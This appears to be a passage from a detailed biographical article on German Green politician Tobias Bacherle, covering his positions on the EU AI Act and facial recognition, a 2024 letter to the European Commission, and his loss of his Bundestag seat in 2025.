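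Bacherle mainly criticised the opposition for acting too late. He reminded the conservatives that the Council had fixed its position in December 2022 and that Germany had added a public statement of its own. The AfD had proposed an Article 23 opinion in July, after the Parliament's vote, and had copied half of it from the Parliament. His criticism was fair as a point about procedure, but there was still time to influence the result. Theurer had just told the chamber what the government would still push for in the trilogue, and the Council had yet to approve any compromise. Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU pointed out that the coalition groups had not put forward a motion of their own.

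### Foundation models: no position from Bacherle

Bacherle did not mention foundation models in the speech, although earlier speakers had spent much of the debate on them. Perhaps he wanted to avoid contradicting either Brantner or Rößner, or perhaps he used a short speech for the subject he cared about more. His two long interviews do not settle the question either. He may have taken a side in the group's internal discussions, but there is no public sign of it.

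A month later, Germany joined France and Italy in proposing self-regulation for foundation models. The digital industry association Bitkom supported them, arguing that a model's size does not indicate its risk and that developers cannot foresee what others will build on it. The three governments lost, and the final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 computing operations in training, must also test them for safety and report serious incidents.

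Hacker said at a Science Media Center (2024) press briefing in January that the three countries' opposition had very probably failed, which he welcomed. Germany agreed to the Act on 2 February 2024. The Social Democrats' negotiators, Marvi and Zorn (2024), expressed relief in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*.

### Four conditions for facial recognition

Bacherle used the end of his speech for biometric identification, which he said the opposition had partly forgotten. The Greens had wanted to exclude live scans completely, "and not only the live scans". Since the Parliament's position already ruled out live identification, he concentrated on the retrospective kind and named four conditions for it. The final Act meets them only in part:

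| Bacherle's condition | Final AI Act, for retrospective identification by the police |
|---|---|
| A judge's order | Partly. A court or an administrative authority must approve a targeted search for a suspect, if necessary up to 48 hours later. The first identification of an unknown suspect needs no approval. |
| Serious crimes only | No. Any criminal offence can be enough. |
| A legal basis | The Act does not provide one. It must come from other EU or national law. |
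| Separate systems | No such rule. |

The exception for first identification matters most, because the police most often need the software to put a name to an unknown face. Bacherle did not explain what he meant by separate systems. He probably wanted to keep the software for searching recordings apart from the live cameras, since both use much the same technology and differ only in the delay.

He also lost on live identification. The Act bans police from using it in principle but allows it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent attack, and to find suspects in listed serious offences. On the day the European Parliament adopted the law, *Offener Brief* (2024), an open letter from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, warned members of the Bundestag that these exceptions would encourage more surveillance.

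Germany could still have met all four conditions by itself. The European Commission confirmed in writing that member states may tighten the rules on both live and retrospective identification. The digital committee held a hearing on this national leeway on 15 May 2024 (Bundestag, *Protokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024). Die Linke had already demanded a ban on facial recognition in public spaces in its motion *Anonymität erhalten* (Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, 2024). Police and civil liberties experts both supported such a ban at another Bundestag hearing, on data protection law (heise online, *Data protection amendment*). The coalition broke up without passing a ban.

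German practice has since moved further from what Bacherle wanted. In October 2024 the coalition itself passed a law allowing federal investigators to compare faces with pictures from the internet, but the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, blocked it. The next government put the plan into its coalition agreement. In summer 2025, the area around Frankfurt's main station became the first place in Germany with regular automated biometric identification, according to a paper published by the Bundestag that calls for anonymity in public. Interior ministers also have plans for facial recognition in football stadiums, according to the same paper.

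Supervision of the AI Act has been slow to start. Germany should have named its authorities by August 2025. That October the Greens, now in opposition, asked in a Bundestag motion for enough staff at the Federal Network Agency, the telecommunications and energy regulator that was to supervise the Act. They also wanted an independent chamber for sensitive cases to have its own department and head. Bacherle had raised the same concern about independence in March 2023, when he expected the agency to supervise the Digital Services Act but thought it needed reform.

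The Bundestag was still debating implementation in March 2026, when Wildberger (2026), in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, told of a Munich founder who found a first customer in the United States because the legal framework there was quicker. The digital committee reported on the Greens' motion in June, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). That month the EU was already completing a law to simplify the Act's application, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026).

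### Which risks he talked about

Bacherle addressed several AI risks, namely surveillance, biased data, deepfakes, manipulation through platforms' algorithms, and economic disruption, and he worried that Europe would fall behind. He did not mention loss of human control over AI or a catastrophe caused by it in the speech or in either interview. No such statement has turned up elsewhere, although he may have made one in a less prominent setting.

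Catastrophic risk from AI came up in the Bundestag, but nobody made it a main argument. At the hearing in May 2023, Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI listed self-replication among the unexpected behaviours that large models might develop. In the October debate, Rößner cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as one of the scientists warning of risks. Theurer mentioned Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end humanity, but only to say that one need not go that far.

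## The last year of the mandate and the lost seat, 2024–2025

On 12 July 2024, the day the EU published the AI Act in its official journal, Bacherle and five other Green members of the Bundestag wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, about what should come next. He had reason to expect another fourteen months in parliament, but he lost his seat in an election seven months later.

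### The letter to Ursula von der Leyen

As coordinator on the digital committee, Bacherle signed *Digitalpolitische Prioritäten der nächsten Europäischen Kommission* (2024), a letter by the AG Digitales der Bundestagsfraktion Bündnis 90/Die Grünen. The other signatories were Rößner, Außendorf, Konstantin von Notz, Misbah Khan and Renate Künast. The letter was well timed, because the European Parliament was to vote on von der Leyen's second term six days later and she wanted its Green members' support.

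Their first demand was to protect enforcement of the new digital laws from political influence. The Commission is a political body, yet it investigates the largest platforms itself, and the Digital Services Act can affect what people may say online. The signatories feared that politicians with contempt for the rule of law might abuse these powers. They asked for a new Commission department for digital affairs, with rules to keep politicians out of its investigations and a chief enforcement officer able to stand up to the commissioners. In the longer term, they wanted an independent European agency to take over the most sensitive powers.

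This resembled Bacherle's usual question about who might copy a European law, but the danger now came from inside Europe. The main difficulty, which the signatories did not discuss, is that EU case law going back to 1958 limits how much discretion the Commission can give an agency. The Commission that took office in December 2024 kept the old department.

The letter's signatories wanted the Commission to bring foundation models quickly under the Digital Markets Act, a position Bacherle had not stated in the Bundestag debate. The act is an EU competition law for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. It places duties on a gatekeeper for each "core platform service" that the Commission designates, such as a search engine or an app store. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a competitor's. Applying such rules to foundation models would limit market power,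 but it would not settle whether developers should have binding duties to test and document their models, the question that had divided Brantner and Rößner.

The signatories also wanted publicly supported computing infrastructure and open-source language models in all European languages, with free access for public authorities and non-governmental organisations. To limit environmental harm, they proposed a "Digital Sustainability Act" to record and reduce the energy used by AI and other digital technology.

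The passage on privacy largely repeated what Bacherle had said in 2023, so his group's other digital specialists evidently shared his opposition to client-side scanning and to searches of unencrypted messages. The passage also rejected storing everyone's connection data and requiring age checks that would end anonymous internet use.

The signatories also opposed any weakening of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and asked only for better enforcement. In November 2025 the Commission instead proposed amending the regulation, partly to make it easier to train AI on personal data.

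Bacherle was probably most involved in the passage on foreign policy, because he sat on the Committee on Foreign Affairs. It called for a "much more active" digital foreign policy in response to cyberattacks, disinformation and internet shutdowns by authoritarian states. Under its proposals, the EU would add systematic attacks from abroad, especially on IT systems, to its list of crimes and consider sanctions against those responsible. The EU would also continue the Trade and Technology Council with the United States at the level of officials and set up a similar council with South Korea, which the Bundestag had requested that same month in a motion on the Indo-Pacific.

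The last request in this passage was for the Commission to use talks with other countries to promote the "Brussels effect", the tendency of those countries and of companies to adopt EU rules. Bacherle had heard in Kyoto that small states hoped for European rules. The letter implies that Europe has to work to get its rules adopted, which is more realistic than his speech of October 2023.

### Speaking to Riyadh from Berlin

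The signatories had also asked the Commission to preserve the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies, technical experts and campaigners discuss the internet without taking binding decisions. Its 2024 meeting took place in Riyadh from 15 to 19 December, according to the forum's programme for parliamentarians, *Building a Multistakeholder Digital Future* (2024). Bacherle was to speak on 17 December about young people in digital policy. He joined by video because the Bundestag had voted the day before on what he called "our snap elections" and was to sit again the day after.

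Bacherle's video froze during the Internet Governance Forum session *Leading the digital transformation journey* (2024), leaving a gap in the captions, but his main argument is clear. He said that when people organised demonstrations on the messenger Telegram, older politicians asked whether Germany could ban it. He was probably referring to the protests against pandemic rules in the winter of 2021–22, when Interior Minister Faeser did not rule out shutting Telegram down. He said younger people saw Telegram as their information space: "We don't shut down your TV stations or your newspapers as well." He described the large platforms as companies that want to make money but also run critical infrastructure for political debate.

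Bacherle also said that many of the ways to reach a member of parliament are informal and that people learn them only by taking part. He recommended youth councils with their own budgets, and money for young people to travel to meetings. A friend of his had chaired the Bundestag's commission on children for six months and had invited children as its only guests.

Bacherle did not mention the human rights record of the host, Saudi Arabia. Sahar Albazar, an Egyptian member of parliament, was on the same panel, but he did not repeat his 2023 criticism of Egypt for imprisoning people for private messages. On the voting age and access for young people, he agreed "completely" with Dansa Kourouma, who presided over the interim legislature that Guinea's military rulers had set up after a coup. He spoke for only a few minutes, on a bad connection and in a session about another subject, so his remarks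 are poor evidence of what he said to such governments in private. They still show how little room such a forum leaves for the criticism he wanted Europe to be credible enough to make.

### The coalition breaks up

The vote that had kept Bacherle in Berlin was formally a vote of confidence. On 6 November 2024, after a long quarrel over the budget, Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed Finance Minister Christian Lindner, the leader of the Free Democrats. The Free Democrats left the coalition, and the Social Democrats and Greens continued to govern without a majority. The digital minister, Volker Wissing, left the Free Democrats and stayed in office.

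The Bundestag cannot dissolve itself, so a chancellor who wants an early election has to ask for a vote of confidence and lose it. The federal president then has 21 days to dissolve the chamber, and the election must follow within 60 days of the dissolution. Scholz lost the vote on 16 December, as he intended, and the Greens helped by abstaining. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier dissolved the Bundestag on 27 December and set the election for 23 February 2025, seven months before the planned date.

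Bills that the Bundestag has not passed by the end of its term lapse. This affected Bacherle less than many of his colleagues, since most of his work concerned EU laws, which continued in Brussels. But it ended two plans on subjects he cared about, both still ministry drafts. One would have required messengers to offer end-to-end encryption where technically possible. The other would have let investigators have providers freeze a suspect's connection data, as an alternative to storing everyone's. The next coalition instead agreed to make providers store all users' internet addresses for three months.

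### Fourth in Böblingen, fourteenth on the list

The early election also brought forward the contest for places on the party lists. The Greens in Baden-Württemberg held their list assembly in Reutlingen on 7 December 2024, according to another candidate's application (Brede 2024, *Bewerbung*). Bacherle again received place 14, as the state's returning officer confirms (Nesch 2025, *Bekanntmachung der Landeswahlleiterin des Landes Baden-Württemberg über die zugelassenen Landeslisten*). For 2021, however, the federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin) lists him at position 13, perhaps because a candidate ahead of him had withdrawn after the party conference.

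His result in the constituency was worse than in 2021 and left him in the same place, fourth:

| Candidate | Party | First votes, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Share, 2021 | In the new Bundestag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Biadacz | CDU | 76,031 | 37.3% | 29.7% | Yes, for the constituency |
| Markus Frohnmaier | AfD | 34,826 | 17.1% | 8.3% | Yes, from the list |
| Jasmina Hostert | Social Democrats | 34,197 | 16.8% | 21.1% | Yes, from the list |
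| Tobias Bacherle | Greens | 27,409 | 13.5% | 15.6% | No |
| Florian Toncar | Free Democrats | 12,438 | 6.1% | 16.6% | No |

The 2021 and 2025 elections are comparable because the latest constituency boundary changes did not affect the state, according to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Rechtsgrundlagen der Wahl zum 21. Deutschen Bundestag am 23 Februar 2025*. Bacherle lost about 2,800 votes although turnout rose. There is little sign that voters rejected him in particular, since his share of first votes fell by about two percentage points while his party's share of second votes in Böblingen fell by almost three.

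As in 2021, Bacherle's seat depended on the party list. The Greens won 12 seats in Baden-Württemberg, down from 18, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Endgültige Bundestagsmandate 2025 nach Parteien, Länder und Geschlecht*. Three went to constituency winners, which left nine for the list. Two of those winners, Zoe Mayer in Karlsruhe and Chantal Kopf in Freiburg, were seventh and ninth on the list. Because both already had seats, the nine list seats went to candidates down to place 11.

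Simone Fischer, the third winner, took Stuttgart I with 28.3 per cent, according to the preliminary count in the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Erstimmenmehrheit in den Wahlkreisen in Baden-Württemberg* (2025). She was in place 15 on the list, directly behind Bacherle, and entered the Bundestag while he did not. Her win did not keep him out, because if she had lost, the seat would have gone to Jan-Lukas Schmitt in place 12. Anna Christmann, who had been the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, was in place 13 and also lost her seat.

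Bacherle was therefore third in line and needed 15 Green seats in the state. *Results of the 2025 German federal election*, a compilation of the official figures, makes it possible to estimate how far away that was. To divide the Greens' national total among the states, the returning officer divides each state's second votes by the same number and rounds the result:

865,738 second votes ÷ 69,400 = 12.47, so 12 seats

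According to *Results of the 2025 German federal election*, the Greens were thus about 1,800 votes short of a thirteenth seat, which would have gone to Schmitt. A fifteenth seat required a result of at least 14.5, or roughly 140,000 more votes across the state. The Greens would have needed 16 per cent more votes than they received, and no personal campaign in Böblingen could have won that many.

Biadacz had held Böblingen since 2017, and a list seat like Bacherle's has no successor in a particular constituency, so some biographies are wrong to say that Biadacz "succeeded" Bacherle. The Greens had six fewer seats in the state, so nobody took Bacherle's place. He could still return during the current term, because the next candidates on the list replace members who leave.

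### Did the electoral reform cost him the seat?

The 2025 election was the first under the traffic-light coalition's 2023 electoral reform. The reform fixed the Bundestag at 630 members, down from the 736 elected in 2021, and abolished surplus seats and the extra seats that balanced them. A party now receives only the seats its second votes entitle it to. If it wins more constituencies in a state than it has seats there, the winners with the lowest vote shares get no seat.

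This rule kept 23 of the 299 constituency winners in 2025 out of the Bundestag, including six Christian Democrats from Baden-Württemberg. Biadacz's 37.3 per cent was enough to avoid this. The rule could not affect Bacherle, who had not won a constituency.

The smaller chamber is unlikely to have cost him his seat, because the old rules would probably also have produced a Bundestag of about 630 members. In a Bundestag of 736, the same votes would have given the Greens about 14.6 seats in the state, which rounds up to the 15 he needed. But the chamber's size under the old rules depended mainly on the Christian Social Union (CSU), the CDU's Bavarian sister party, which won all 47 constituencies in Bavaria. Those rules left up to three surplus seats unbalanced, so the chamber would have had to grow only until the CSU's second votes entitled it to 44 seats. Those votes were worth about 42 seats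 in a chamber of 598, the old starting point, and 44 in one of 630.

This calculation is rough, and surpluses elsewhere might have added a few seats, but it suggests that Bacherle would have lost under either system. The reform also removed the exception to the 5 per cent threshold for parties that win three constituencies. The Federal Constitutional Court provisionally restored the exception in July 2024, but the Greens did not need it because they were well above the threshold.

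### After the Bundestag

Rebecca Lenhard, who entered the Bundestag in 2025, became the Greens' spokeswoman for digital policy. Jeanne Dillschneider, also a new member, took up the dispute over private messages.

Bacherle stayed in technology policy. He is Germany Senior Lead at the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank, according to an undated profile from the Heinrich Böll Foundation. He also sits on the advisory board of Experiment e.V., a student exchange organisation. According to the profile, he concentrated in parliament on European digital sovereignty, AI and data governance, and the geopolitics of technology. It does not list encryption or the scanning of private messages, the subjects on which he left the fullest public record.
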